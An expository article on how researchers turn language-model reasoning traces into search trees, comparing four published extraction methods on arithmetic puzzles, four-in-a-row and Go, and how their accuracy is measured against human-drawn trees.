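# Reconstructing search trees from reasoning traces and measuring exploration

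## Reasoning traces as search written out in a line

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Early examples are DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B. A trace can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and on a puzzle much of it consists of calculations, remarks that a result is wrong, and further calculations. Proprietary models return only summaries that omit intermediate steps, so their full traces can't be studied. For this reason, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran a board-game tournament among 27 models in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, could analyse the traces of only 14.

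To understand what a model did in a reasoning trace, researchers often describe the trace as a search, and they often test this description on arithmetic puzzles. In the 24 Game, the player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Countdown generalizes the game to any set of numbers and any target. In the versions discussed here, the player must use each number exactly once, as *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) specifies. The player may also use intermediate results in later calculations.

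In these puzzles, a state is the set of numbers still available. A move combines two of them with an operation and replaces them with the result, leaving one number fewer. The goal is a state whose only number is the target. A search tree is a diagram of the states the solver has considered. Its root is the starting state, every state is a node, and a line joins each node to the state from which the solver reached it. A branch is a node together with everything explored below it. A dead end is a state that misses the target and has no moves left. Backtracking means going back to an earlier state to try a different continuation.

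*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) contains a small Countdown puzzle that shows these parts, a search for 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search program begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but this leaves the 3 unused, so it continues. From 3 and 10 it gets 13 and then 7, both dead ends. It returns to the root and tries 2 × 3 = 6, then gets 11 and 1 from 5 and 6, which also fail. It returns to the root again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, which uses all the numbers. This is depth-first order, in which the program follows one opening move to the bottom before trying the next. A breadth-first search would have listed all the opening moves (2 × 5, 2 × 3, 2 + 3 and the rest) before going a step deeper on each.

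Either search can be written down as a string of text. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote out searches for 500,000 Countdown puzzles, including dead ends and backtracking, and trained a small language model on them. It solved about 51% of puzzles with new input numbers, compared with 26% for a model trained only on the correct paths. Their format labels every node, so a return to an earlier state appears as a line such as "Moving to Node #0,0". A few lines of code can rebuild the tree from this text. The traces of ordinary reasoning models don't have these labels, which causes most of the difficulty in reconstructing their trees.

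### A short trace and its tree

In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12. All three found (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta reached it directly, though Grok also checked the result, while DeepSeek-R1 also tried combinations that fail. The following trace is invented, but it borrows two of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts and adds a repetition at the end.

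> Let me start with 11 + 11 = 22. And 12 / 3 = 4, so 22 + 4 = 26. Too big. Hmm, with the 22: 22 − 3 = 19, plus 12 is 31. Worse. What about 11 / 11 = 1? Then 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 × 12 = 24. That works. Let me see if there is another way. 12 / 3 = 4, then 11 + 11 = 22, and 4 + 22 = 26. No.

In words, its tree looks like this, with each further indent one move deeper:

- Start: 3, 11, 11, 12
  - 11 + 11 = 22, leaving 3, 12, 22
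    - 12 / 3 = 4, leaving 4, 22
      - 22 + 4 = 26, a dead end
    - 22 − 3 = 19, leaving 12, 19
      - 19 + 12 = 31, a dead end
  - 11 / 11 = 1, leaving 1, 3, 12
    - 3 − 1 = 2, leaving 2, 12
      - 2 × 12 = 24, the goal
  - 12 / 3 = 4, leaving 4, 11, 11
    - 11 + 11 = 22, leaving 4, 22
      - 4 + 22 = 26, a dead end

The root has three branches, and every attempt is three moves deep because reducing four numbers to one takes three moves. The trace itself is a flat sequence of calculations, and a reader added the indentation. Drawing the tree required several decisions that could not be made from the text alone.

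### What the line leaves out

For example, after the first 26 the model returns to an earlier state, which the text identifies only by "with the 22". Two of the states visited so far contain a 22, the one with 3, 12 and 22 and the one with 4 and 22. The next calculation subtracts a 3, which is no longer available in the state with 4 and 22, so the model must have gone back to 3, 12 and 22. The arithmetic doesn't always identify the state. If the trace had continued after 31 with "3 × 12 = 36" and then broken off, that step would have been legal both from the root, leaving 11, 11 and 36, and after 11 + 11, leaving 22 and 36. Only the first reading gives the root an extra branch, and the text would not show which reading is correct.

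The gap seems to matter for the models as well as for their readers. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, observe that when a model backtracks or switches branches, its trace does not identify the earlier state it returns to. In three planning tasks (stacking blocks, crossing a grid, and the box-pushing game Sokoban), they added simple pointers that link each step to its parent in the tree. Models with the pointers solved more problems and searched more efficiently than models without them.

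A trace also rarely shows whether the model finished exploring a branch or abandoned it early. After reaching 31, the invented trace leaves the 22 and turns to 11 / 11. By the count that Gandhi and colleagues use, a state with N numbers offers N(N − 1)/2 pairs times four operations, so 3, 12 and 22 allow twelve moves. The trace contains two of them. None of the twelve leads to 24, but the trace doesn't show that the model established this. The model may have ruled out the other ten moves without writing them down, or it may have left them untried, and the trace could read the same if the solution had been one move further on. Even the labelled format of Stream of Search has this gap, because Gandhi and colleagues chose to leave pruning, the discarding of states that look unpromising, out of the text.

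The second 26 poses a different problem, because the reader knows exactly what the model computed but still has to decide how to count it. The first attempt adds the 11s and then divides 12 by 3. The last attempt does the same two steps in the opposite order, and both leave 4 and 22.

A node can be identified by its path, the sequence of moves that leads to it from the root. The two paths to 26 make the same moves in different orders, so the second 26 is a new node, and the tree has twelve nodes (counting the start) and four completed attempts. A node can also be identified by its state. Then the second arrival at 4, 22 is a revisit, and so is the 26 below it, which leaves ten nodes and three distinct results. The drawing is also no longer a tree, because the state 4, 22 has two parents (3, 12, 22 and 4, 11, 11), and every node in a tree except the root has exactly one. It is a graph, a more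 general figure in which lines can meet again after they separate.

Computer scientists have long had to choose whether to treat repeated states in a search as separate nodes. *Search Trees*, a University of Miami handout, explains that a search tree differs from the set of possible states because one state may appear in the tree several times. *Search Tree vs. Search Graph*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that ignoring duplicates saves the time and memory needed to detect them, but the program may then repeat parts of the search. A researcher measuring a trace needs the duplicates because they show where the model returned to an earlier state. If the researcher counts by path, a model that goes round in circles looks like one that explores widely. Counting by state avoids this but hides the circling, unless the researcher also records the order in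 which the model visited the nodes.

Psychologists faced the same question with people. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) set out to automate the analysis of recordings in which people talk while solving puzzles where letters stand for digits. One of the outputs was a "problem behavior graph" of what the person knew at each moment and what they did next. Because a person may return to the same state of knowledge, the graph has a separate node for every visit, with time running across the page and then down. This is identity by path, or close to it, and it suits a psychologist who cares about the sequence of events. Zeng and colleagues instead record a tree of partial solutions and, separately, the order in which the model moved among them, so a result that the model computes twice can be one leaf with two visits. They call such a repetition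 forgetting, which is an interpretation, because a model might redo a sum on purpose.

Identifying nodes by their state still requires deciding what the state includes. Zeng and colleagues label a node with expressions, such as (11 + 11) and 12/3, whereas the tree above lists the numbers 22 and 4. This usually makes no difference. But in a puzzle with two 2s, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both leave a 4, so the possible continuations are the same even though the model has tried two different operations.

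### Search in the text, in the network and in an outside program

All of this concerns search that a model writes out. Research on language models uses the same words for two other things, and confusing the three leads to claims the evidence does not support.

In one type of system, an ordinary computer program runs the search and calls a language model for parts of it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, which was tested on the 24 Game with GPT-4. The program prompts the model to suggest possible next moves from the remaining numbers, then to rate each resulting state as sure, maybe or impossible. It keeps the five best states and repeats the procedure until three moves have used up the numbers. This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The program stores the tree, including each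 state's parent and children, so researchers don't have to infer it from prose. But the program also decides which states to keep, so the tree's shape reflects the program's rules as much as the model's tendencies.

Some of the work of choosing a move may also happen inside the network, in the layers of computation that produce each token, without appearing in the trace. Qin and colleagues found a sign of this in Countdown. They trained a small model on complete written searches, and for the same amount of computing it did worse than a model that had learned only correct solutions and got several independent tries. They then trained another model on the same searches with one intermediate step removed from the text, and it did about as well as the one trained on solutions. It could apparently look one step ahead without writing the step down, although success on the puzzles is only indirect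 evidence of what the network computed.

The terms used in the literature can be confusing. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compare "external search", where a separate program directs the model, with "internal search", where the model writes a search tree as a line of text within a single response. Internal search is therefore written search in the sense used here, not hidden computation. Gandhi and colleagues make a similar distinction between "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, complains that work on Tree of Thoughts-type systems often uses inconsistent terms, and proposes returning to the classical ones.

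A search tree reconstructed from a trace represents only the written search, with a node for each move in the text. It leaves out any move the network evaluated internally but never wrote down, however much that move influenced the outcome. It also includes every node of a long written branch even if the branch had no bearing on the answer, which appears to be the case for much of the deeper lookahead in the board-game traces that Chen and colleagues studied.

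## Turning a trace into a tree

A person can draw the tree of one short trace by hand. Chen and colleagues had 9,696 traces from 1,092 games, and at that scale an extractor does the work. An extractor is a program, usually a language model, that takes in a trace and returns a tree.

A person or program that builds a tree from a trace has to decide five things: where to cut the text into units, what each unit does, which earlier node it continues from, whether it repeats a node already in the tree, and when a branch is finished. Some extractors make these decisions one at a time, while others give the whole trace to a language model and have it return a finished tree. With the second method, the decisions depend on how the prompt is worded, so they are easy to overlook.

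### Cutting the text and labelling the pieces

The largest unit in common use is a "thought", meaning everything the model writes about one approach before it switches to another. Researchers often find where thoughts begin and end by searching for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Paragraphs are easier to find, because a program can split the text at blank lines. Chen and colleagues split traces this way for an experiment in which they deleted parts of a trace and reran the model. One paragraph can contain several moves at different depths, so they had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, label each paragraph with the first move it belonged to, the later moves it simulated, and the depth of each move.

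In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut traces more finely, roughly into sentences. They developed their method on 120 traces, which came to 46,984 steps, or about 390 per trace. But sentences don't correspond one-to-one with moves. In the invented trace above, "Then 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 × 12 = 24" contains two moves and "Hmm" contains none.

Zeng and colleagues use a language model to identify the steps, without splitting the trace beforehand. In the 24 Game the steps are fairly clear, since each one combines two numbers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they prompt the model to group runs of routine algebra into one node and leave out set-up and checking. The depth of a MATH-500 tree therefore depends partly on how much algebra the model treats as routine.

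Each unit then needs a label for what it does, and the most basic distinction is between considering a move and merely mentioning one. Chen and colleagues built a simple parser that looks for the three ways their models write a square's coordinates. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, whereas a human annotator found 6.3 moves under consideration. The parser's count is higher because models also write coordinates when they describe the board. For example, "White has a piece at (1,3)" names a square without simulating anything, and it can be distinguished from a move only by the meaning of the sentence.

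Finer labels are harder to assign. When the invented trace reaches 26 and continues "Too big", the remark could apply to that one result or mark the end of a whole branch. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with statements of fact. A sentence may draw a new inference, repeat something given in the puzzle, or confirm that a fact still holds. They eventually decided to treat these readings as interchangeable as long as the sentence named the same fact, because the fact ends up at the same node in each case.

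### Why marker words are weak evidence

Counting words like "wait" would avoid all this reading, but the count can include words that don't mark a new approach. In a trace that Zeng and colleagues print in full, DeepSeek-R1 makes 24 from 2, 8, 10 and 10 and writes "wait" six times. Three of these start a new approach, for example "Wait, maybe using division." The model uses the other three to comment on a result it has just reached (10 − 10 is 0), to remind itself to use all the numbers, and to react to the correct answer.

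The model also starts attempts without either marker. It sometimes uses "maybe", "what if" or "another approach", and sometimes no distinctive phrase at all. For example, after 8 × 2 = 16, it subtracts one 10 from the other, gets 16 again, and in the next sentence adds the 10s instead. Cutting this trace at every "wait" would put half the cuts where no new attempt begins and miss many of the places where one does.

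Correctly detecting a switch doesn't show whether the model had reason to switch. Li and colleagues checked the steps where marker words suggested that the model had abandoned an approach too early. In half of them, the abandoned branch could not have led to a solution. Marker words don't distinguish these cases, because "alternatively" is equally natural after a failed attempt or a promising one.

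A model's wording can also change during training while it continues to search. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on Countdown with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Qwen-2.5-3B improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers traced the difference to four behaviors that Qwen had before training: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

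Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts, for instance by stating that a result was too high. Later it tried one solution after another without comment until one came out right. To stop at the right answer, it must still have been comparing its results with the target in some way, but the number of checking phrases would fall, which could be mistaken for a sign that it had given up checking. An extractor that follows the arithmetic would find the attempts in both kinds of trace.

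### Attaching, merging and closing

Each unit that counts as a move needs a parent. In the 24 Game, the extractor can often infer the parent from the numbers, as in the invented trace. In a board game, nearly every empty square is available at nearly every point, so the extractor has to rely on phrases such as "then" and "after that", or on a default rule. The default rule attaches a new move to the line currently under discussion, even when the text gives no basis for doing so.

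The DeepSeek-R1 trace also shows why merging matters. The model computes 10 − 8/2 = 6 three times within a few sentences. The first time, it considers multiplying the 6 by "10 - something" and stops there. The second time, it multiplies the 6 by the other 10 to get 60, and the third time, it subtracts the 6 from the other 10 to get 4. An extractor draws three narrow branches if it keeps these occurrences separate, or a single node with several continuations if it merges them. The same sentences can therefore look like wide exploration near the root or thorough work on one idea.

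The model then abandons the 4 because it supposedly "uses 10 twice". The puzzle contains two 10s, so the attempt was legal but missed the target. The tree will contain a rejected branch if the extractor records the model's verdict, or a legal dead end if it checks the branch against the rules of the game. Researchers need the verdict to study the model's judgments and the check to determine whether those judgments were correct.

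Some reasoning doesn't fit in the tree. Shortly before the solution, DeepSeek-R1 writes that 24 can be 3 × 8 and looks for a way to make a 3. This is working backwards, and a tree of moves from the starting numbers has no node for "make 3 from 2, 10 and 10". The idea seems to have led the model to its answer, 8 × (2 + 10/10), but the tree makes it look as though the model started with 10/10.

### A nested list from a single reading

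Four published extractors divide this work differently. Chen and colleagues leave nearly all of it to one reading by GPT-5. Their game, four-in-a-row, has a board of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. GPT-5 receives a player model's whole response, reasoning and final answer together, and returns a nested list such as this one:

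`[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]`

Each pair gives a row and a column, counted from zero. Each list begins with a move, and any lists inside it are the replies to that move. Drawn as a tree, the example looks like this:

- Current position
  - (2,4), a move by the model
    - (1,3), a reply by the opponent
    - (2,2), another reply by the opponent
  - (0,3), a move by the model, with no reply considered

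The tree has a breadth of two at the root and a depth of two plies, a ply being one move by one player.

Chen and colleagues wrote the first version of the prompt by hand. An optimization program then generated new versions, tested them against trees that people had annotated, and kept the wording that gave the most accurate extractions. The final prompt, which is several pages long, requires GPT-5 to include every first move that the model explicitly proposes in the trace, even quick tests and moves it rejects at once, along with the move it finally plays. Levels must strictly alternate between the model and its opponent. GPT-5 must not infer moves, so it ignores a phrase like "block there" unless the model has already named the exact square in the same branch. A reply that the model considers after one first move is not included under another unless the model repeats it there.

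When a model plans several moves without mentioning the opponent's replies, GPT-5 can't enter the plan as a sequence, because the tree must alternate between players and GPT-5 may not infer the missing moves. If the model writes a phrase like "I could fill (2,1),(2,2),(2,3)" about its next three turns, the prompt has GPT-5 enter each square as a separate first move. Similarly, if the model notes that the opponent needs three more squares to complete a column, GPT-5 enters them as three alternative replies.

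These rules turn some sequences into sets of alternatives, which makes a tree broader and shallower than the plan it came from. This matters because the study's main results compare breadth with depth. The size of the effect on those results depends on how often the models write such sequences.

### The tree first, the route afterwards

Zeng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace twice, building the tree on the first reading. For the 24 Game, every node is a partial solution that shows the calculations made so far and the numbers still unused. From 9, 3, 12 and 8, for example, a first step might give "9-3, 12, 8". Each node also includes its parent's node number, and a completed attempt includes its result. If two nodes have the same partial calculation and unused numbers, the model must merge them.

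In the second reading, Gemini receives the puzzle, the trace and the finished tree, and lists the jumps the reasoning made between nodes. For each jump, it gives the start node, the end node and one of three labels: calculate, verify or backtrack.

For the invented trace for 3, 11, 11 and 12, the first reading should give ten nodes. The route goes from the start through 11 + 11 and 12/3 to the result 26. It returns to 11 + 11 and continues to 31, then returns to the start and reaches 24 through 11/11. In the final attempt, it goes from the start to 12/3 and adds the 11s, which leads to a state already in the tree. That state's only parent is the node for 11 + 11, so the tree has no line for this last calculation. Only the list of jumps records that the model reached the state by a second path.

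The backtrack label applies only when the model explicitly gives up one approach and starts another. The route must then pass through the parent of the new attempt, and the prompt forbids a direct calculation from the old attempt to the new one. These rules work well when the model says that an attempt has failed. Qwen's late Countdown traces go from one attempt to the next without comment, so Gemini would have to decide whether that counts as giving up. The rules fit the final attempt in the invented trace even less well. The model has just found 24 and is looking for another way, so it hasn't abandoned anything, but its return to the start isn't a verification or a calculation either.

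When verification repeats the work of an intermediate node, the route goes to that node and back. When it checks an answer only in general terms, the route goes to the starting node and back, even though the text doesn't mention the start. For example, a check that recalculates 11/11 and 3 − 1 adds visits to those nodes, while "yes, that's correct" adds a visit to the starting node. Using an earlier result in a new calculation doesn't count as repeating the earlier work.

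DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes a whole 24 Game attempt as a single expression, as in "What if I do (10 * 10) - (8 * 2)?", and the prompt does not specify how to extract it. The expression contains three moves. The extractor could place two partial solutions between the start and the result, or connect the result directly to the start, and this choice affects depth.

### Nodes with times and verdicts

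*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses life-and-death problems from the board game Go, which are local positions where a player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. Gemini 2.5 Pro again reads the trace, without the correct solution, and builds a tree with a root, move nodes and judgment nodes. A move node records the player's colour and the point on the board. A judgment node ends a branch with a verdict of win, lose or undetermined. In an example from the paper's prompt, Black plays T14, White answers S13, and the branch ends with the judgment "Black lives", which counts as a win.

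The nodes are numbered in the order they appear in the trace. A program goes through them in that order and records each time the model switches from the branch of one candidate first move to that of another. A switch to a branch the model has already visited counts as backtracking, even if no phrase in the trace announces the return.

The rules for admitting a move are narrower than Chen and colleagues'. Moves that the trace mentions but does not analyse get no node, and neither do descriptions of the board, restatements or general comparisons. Remarks such as "has one liberty" (one empty point next to a group, which keeps it from capture) are not recorded as judgments if the line continues. The extractor may not invent moves to complete a line. If the trace leaves out White's reply, the extractor can record two Black moves in a row, because each node carries a colour.

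The procedure then checks the tree's structure. The tree must have exactly one root, only moves may follow the root, every branch must end in a judgment, and the timestamps must increase. If a branch has no ending, the procedure adds an undetermined judgment. It also merges identical moves under the same parent. Bai and colleagues also run several extractors in parallel, then choose the final tree by applying rules and comparing the extractors' outputs.

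The structural check makes the trees uniform, but it inserts nodes that correspond to nothing in the text. An undetermined ending may mean that the model expressed doubt or that it never returned to the branch. Judgments also count as nodes, so the sizes of these trees are not comparable with those of four-in-a-row trees, which contain only moves.

Bai and colleagues also include some proprietary models, for which they build trees from the published summaries of the reasoning. They treat each of these trees as a record of the summary and do not try to expand it. One sentence in a summary can compress several branches, so a tree may be small because the search was small or because the summary was short.

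### A program that keeps the state

Of the four extractors, Li and colleagues' gives the language model the narrowest task. Their parser, Qwen3.8-27B, assigns each step one of seven operations and records the step's content in a fixed format, without access to the tree. An ordinary program, which they call the engine, takes the operations in order and updates the tree after each one. The examples in this table are invented.

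| Operation | Example | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | "11 + 11 = 22" | adds a node holding the result |
| Assume | "Suppose Bob lives in house 1" | opens a branch for the hypothesis |
| Verify | "26 is not 24" | records the verdict at the node |
| Prune | "So 22 leads nowhere" | closes the node and everything below it |
| Confirm | "The answer is (3 − 11/11) × 12" | commits the answer |
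| Restate | "So we have 22" | notes the repetition at the node |
| Meta | "Let me think" | nothing |

Li and colleagues apply the method to the 24 Game, to logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and to planning problems such as stacking blocks. For each task they write a schema that lists the possible objects, facts and actions. The parser must express every step in the schema's terms, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry. The engine can then detect a repetition even when the wording is very different.

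The parser labels the trace fifteen steps at a time. Its input also includes the previous fifteen steps, the labels it gave them, and a few similar steps from other traces with their correct labels. It labels each trace five times and uses a majority vote to choose the label for each step. The similar examples helped most. On the planning problems, they raised agreement with the reference labels by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the parser's own earlier labels. Adding the labels of the next fifteen steps made the results slightly worse.

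The engine determines where each step belongs in the tree, because the parser does not. It attaches a derived result to the node that the result depends on, or to the current end of the line if the step names no such node. For most other operations, it finds the node that already holds the relevant content. Each node also stores the state of the puzzle at that point, such as the numbers still unused, and the engine computes this state from the steps so far. If a claim in the trace contradicts the stored state, the engine keeps both, so the contradiction remains visible.

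Using the stored state, a separate program can test whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given node. This test is not strictly part of drawing the tree, but it shows whether a branch the model closed could in fact no longer lead to a correct solution. That check is needed for cases like DeepSeek-R1's mistaken objection about the two 10s.

This approach needs more preparation than the others. Each new task requires its own schema and its own rules for updating the state, and the approach works only where a program can check the answers and the search space is finite. Li and colleagues also tuned the parser to the way Qwen3 models write, and warn that traces from another model family would require new tuning and checks.

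### Where the extractors differ

The four extractors would produce different trees even if none of them made a mistake.

| Extractor | What it merges | What it does with unstated steps | How revisits appear | What the language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | the same move under the same parent | leaves them out, but expands lists of squares into separate moves | they don't | the whole tree |
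| Zeng and colleagues | the same partial solution, anywhere in the tree | adds returns to a parent or to the start | as repeated entries in the list of jumps | the tree, then the route |
| Bai and colleagues | the same move under the same parent | leaves out unstated moves, adds undetermined endings | through timestamps, if the return adds new nodes | moves, parents and verdicts, subject to a check of form |
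| Li and colleagues | nothing automatically; it matches equal results by content | attaches a step to the current line if it names no other node | as records of the steps that returned to a result | the operation and content of each step |

The difference that most directly affects breadth is whether a move the trace mentions only briefly counts as a branch. Suppose a model writes that it could play A, B or C, examines only A, and then plays A. The root has three branches under the rules of Chen and colleagues, but one under those of Bai and colleagues. Both counts are reasonable, since naming a move may show that the model considered it, or only that it listed the legal moves before beginning. But the claim that a model "considers three moves" means little without the rule used to count them, and comparisons of breadth across studies that use different rules are even less meaningful.

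The nested list records revisits least well. When a four-in-a-row trace returns to an earlier first move, GPT-5 adds any new replies to the existing node without showing that the model left it in between. This matters little for studying how far ahead models look, but it makes the trees unsuitable for measuring how often models return to earlier moves. The timestamps used by Bai and colleagues preserve more. If the model returns to a candidate and tries a new reply, the new node has a late number. If it only repeats old moves, the extractor reuses the old nodes, and the revisit can disappear. The method is therefore likely to miss some purely redundant revisits, which a study of redundancy most needs to count.

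Zeng and colleagues merge equal partial solutions wherever they occur, which works because a state in the 24 Game is small enough to write out in full. A position in Go depends on every stone, so the same move in two branches usually leads to different positions. Merging those nodes would lose that difference, so Bai and colleagues have good reason to keep them separate.

The extractors also differ in how a researcher would find an error. If GPT-5 or Gemini places a reply under the wrong first move, the tree is still well-formed, with one root and a legal parent for every node, so someone has to reread the trace to detect the mistake. The engine of Li and colleagues always builds the same tree from the same labels, so a researcher can trace a misplaced node back to the sentence the parser misread or the rule that placed it there. But an early mistake can affect everything after it, because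 the engine interprets each step using the tree it has built so far.

None of this shows which extractor is most accurate. A language model that reads the whole trace can use context outside a parser's fifteen-step window, and it may correctly place an unclear step that a fixed default would misplace.

### When the model writes the parent down

Much of this processing exists to identify each step's parent, which the model could have recorded in a few characters. In the LinTree experiments by Kang and colleagues, models that recorded the parent with pointers performed better on planning tasks.

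The pointers helped, which suggests that a model, like an extractor, has to work out from context which state it has returned to, and that it sometimes gets this wrong. If an ordinary trace already identified each parent in a form the model could easily use, adding pointers should make little difference. Part of the improvement might have other causes, such as the practice a model gets in keeping track of states when it learns to write pointers.

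Pointers would also make the tree almost trivial to extract, as the node labels in Stream of Search do. But they don't help with existing reasoning models, whose traces lack them, and a model trained to write pointers may search differently.

In ordinary traces, an extractor can read ahead, which the model could not do when it wrote the text, and a later calculation may show which state the model had gone back to. But this only works if the model continued from a single earlier state. If it failed to track which numbers it had used and continued from a mixture of two earlier states, the step has no correct parent.

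## How accurate the reconstructed trees are

Researchers usually check an extractor for mistakes by comparing its trees with trees that people have drawn from the same traces. They measure the difference by tree edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one tree into the other. An edit inserts or deletes a node or, in some versions, changes a node's label.

Suppose a person reads a four-in-a-row trace and draws this tree:

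- Current position
  - (2,4)
    - (1,3)
    - (2,2)
  - (0,3)

An extractor reads the same trace but attaches the reply (2,2) to the wrong first move:

- Current position
  - (2,4)
    - (1,3)
  - (0,3)
    - (2,2)

Two edits repair the second tree: delete (2,2) under (0,3) and insert it under (2,4). Tree similarity converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1:

tree similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

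Each tree has five nodes, counting the current position, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The same mistake in a tree of fifty nodes would give a similarity of 0.96. The faulty tree also has the correct breadth, depth and four squares, so a researcher who wanted only those would not notice the error.

### The four-in-a-row validation

Chen and colleagues tested their extractor on 140 traces, ten from each of the 14 models whose full traces they could read. They had not used any of these traces to tune the extraction prompt. An annotator read each trace and drew its tree by hand, and GPT-5's trees had a similarity of 0.956 to the annotator's.

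Only 75.0% of GPT-5's trees matched the annotator's completely, but the overall score was still 0.956 because most of the errors were small. The median imperfect tree differed by a single node. If the 105 perfect trees score 1, the other 35 need to average only about 0.82 to give that score. One missing or misplaced move lowers the score of an eight-move tree, about the average size here, to roughly that level.

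Larger trees are also more likely to contain an error. If an extractor got each node right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 78% of eight-node trees entirely right but only 22% of fifty-node trees.

Parts of GPT-5's trees matched the annotator's more often than whole trees did. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on the maximum depth in 98.6% of traces, on the breadth at the root in 87.9%, on the links between moves in 85.0% and on the set of moves in 84.3%. The errors largely cancel out in averages over many traces. The annotator found 800 first moves and GPT-5 found 796, so the average breadth is almost the same even though about one trace in eight had the wrong breadth. The trees are therefore better evidence about a model's average behaviour than about what it did on one turn.

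GPT-5 makes errors more often further down the tree. Recall, the share of the annotator's moves that GPT-5 also found, was 0.973 at depth 1, 0.930 at depth 2, 0.895 at depth 3 and 0.837 at depth 4. Precision, the share of GPT-5's moves that the annotator also had, fell from 0.977 at depth 1 to 0.837 at depth 4.

The overall similarity is a weak measure of accuracy on these deeper moves, because 800 of the annotator's 1,150 moves are at depth 1. A first move always continues from the current position, so the extractor has to work out the parent move, which is probably the hardest part of the job, only for the other 350.

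Chen and colleagues conclude from their trees that the deeper moves in a trace have little influence on the move a model plays. Errors in reconstructing the deeper moves would weaken any statistical link between them and the move played, making their influence look smaller than it is. An error rate of one in six seems too low to explain the finding on its own.

A poor extractor can also have high recall. The pattern-matching parser described earlier recovered 97% of the coordinates the annotator had marked, the same share as GPT-5, but only about a third of the coordinates the parser found were moves the model was considering. The parser's result supports the claim that GPT-5 overlooked few moves, but doesn't show that GPT-5 put them in the right place.

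### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

The other extractors have similar-looking scores, which measure different things.

| Extractor | Material | Reference | What the score covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 140 four-in-a-row traces | trees an annotator drew | the tree of moves | 0.956 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 24 Game | 82 specially written traces | the trees behind the traces | the shape of the tree; the pattern of jumps | 0.943; 0.940 |
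| Zeng and colleagues, MATH-500 | traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | people judging the output | whether the tree and jumps are correct | 81%; 80% |
| Bai and colleagues | 300 responses to Go problems | two experts judging the output | five properties of the tree | 93–98% |
| Li and colleagues | 120 traces from Qwen3-8B | labels from language models, with human rulings | the label of each step | 0.893–0.951 |

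The first two rows apply the same formula to different versions of edit distance. Zeng and colleagues allow only insertions and deletions and ignore what the nodes contain, so an extracted tree with the right shape would score 1 even if every calculation in it were wrong. Chen and colleagues use a distance designed for labelled trees, in which the order of the branches doesn't matter.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated trees would be. Zeng and colleagues provide a rough baseline by comparing traces from different models on the same problems. On the 24 Game, trees from Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary language model, had an average similarity of 0.360 to DeepSeek-R1's, so an extractor that scores 0.943 is clearly recovering much more than a typical 24 Game tree. On MATH-500, where most problems have only one or two routes to the answer, the two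 models' trees had a similarity of 0.715, so a score of 0.94 would be less impressive there.

Jump similarity has the same weakness on the 24 Game itself. For each trace, a table of nine probabilities records how often each kind of jump (calculation, verification or backtracking) follows each kind, including its own. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such tables, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.873 when compared with each other, so the extractor's 0.940 is not far above the similarity between two quite different models. The score also doesn't measure which nodes the jumps connect.

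For MATH-500, people judged whether the extractor's output was correct. When the researchers ran the extractor three times on each trace, at least one result was correct for 90% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 94% of QwQ-32B's. The extractor can return different trees for the same text, so running it three times helps only if someone can tell which tree is correct.

The experts who worked with Bai and colleagues also judged finished trees, with help from the Go program KataGo. They accepted the set of first moves in 98% of cases, the order of those moves in 97%, the links between moves in 95% and the verdicts at the ends of branches in 93%. Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous wording, such as "this line", which could refer to more than one branch. The experts also judged whether each tree preserved everything the study's measurements depend on, and accepted this in 96% of cases. That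 figure is puzzling because this property includes the verdicts, which they accepted less often.

An extractor's tree can pass a reader's review more easily than it can match a tree drawn independently, because a reader who sees it may accept a plausible placement they would not have chosen.

Li and colleagues score the parser's labels one step at a time, before their engine builds any tree. In their headline figure of 0.89 or above, they treat some different labels as equivalent, mainly where the difference wouldn't change what the engine does. If labels must match exactly, accuracy is 0.813 on the planning problems, 0.901 on the logic puzzles and 0.933 on the 24 Game. The parser also extracts the content of each step, such as which fact it states, and that matched completely in only 78% to 85% of the steps that had such content.

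Even an accuracy of 95% would leave about 20 wrong labels in a trace of 390 steps, the average length in this test. Some of these errors would be harmless, but others could put every later step in the wrong place in the tree. Li and colleagues developed the parser on these same traces, so the figures may overstate its accuracy. A check on new traces is still under way.

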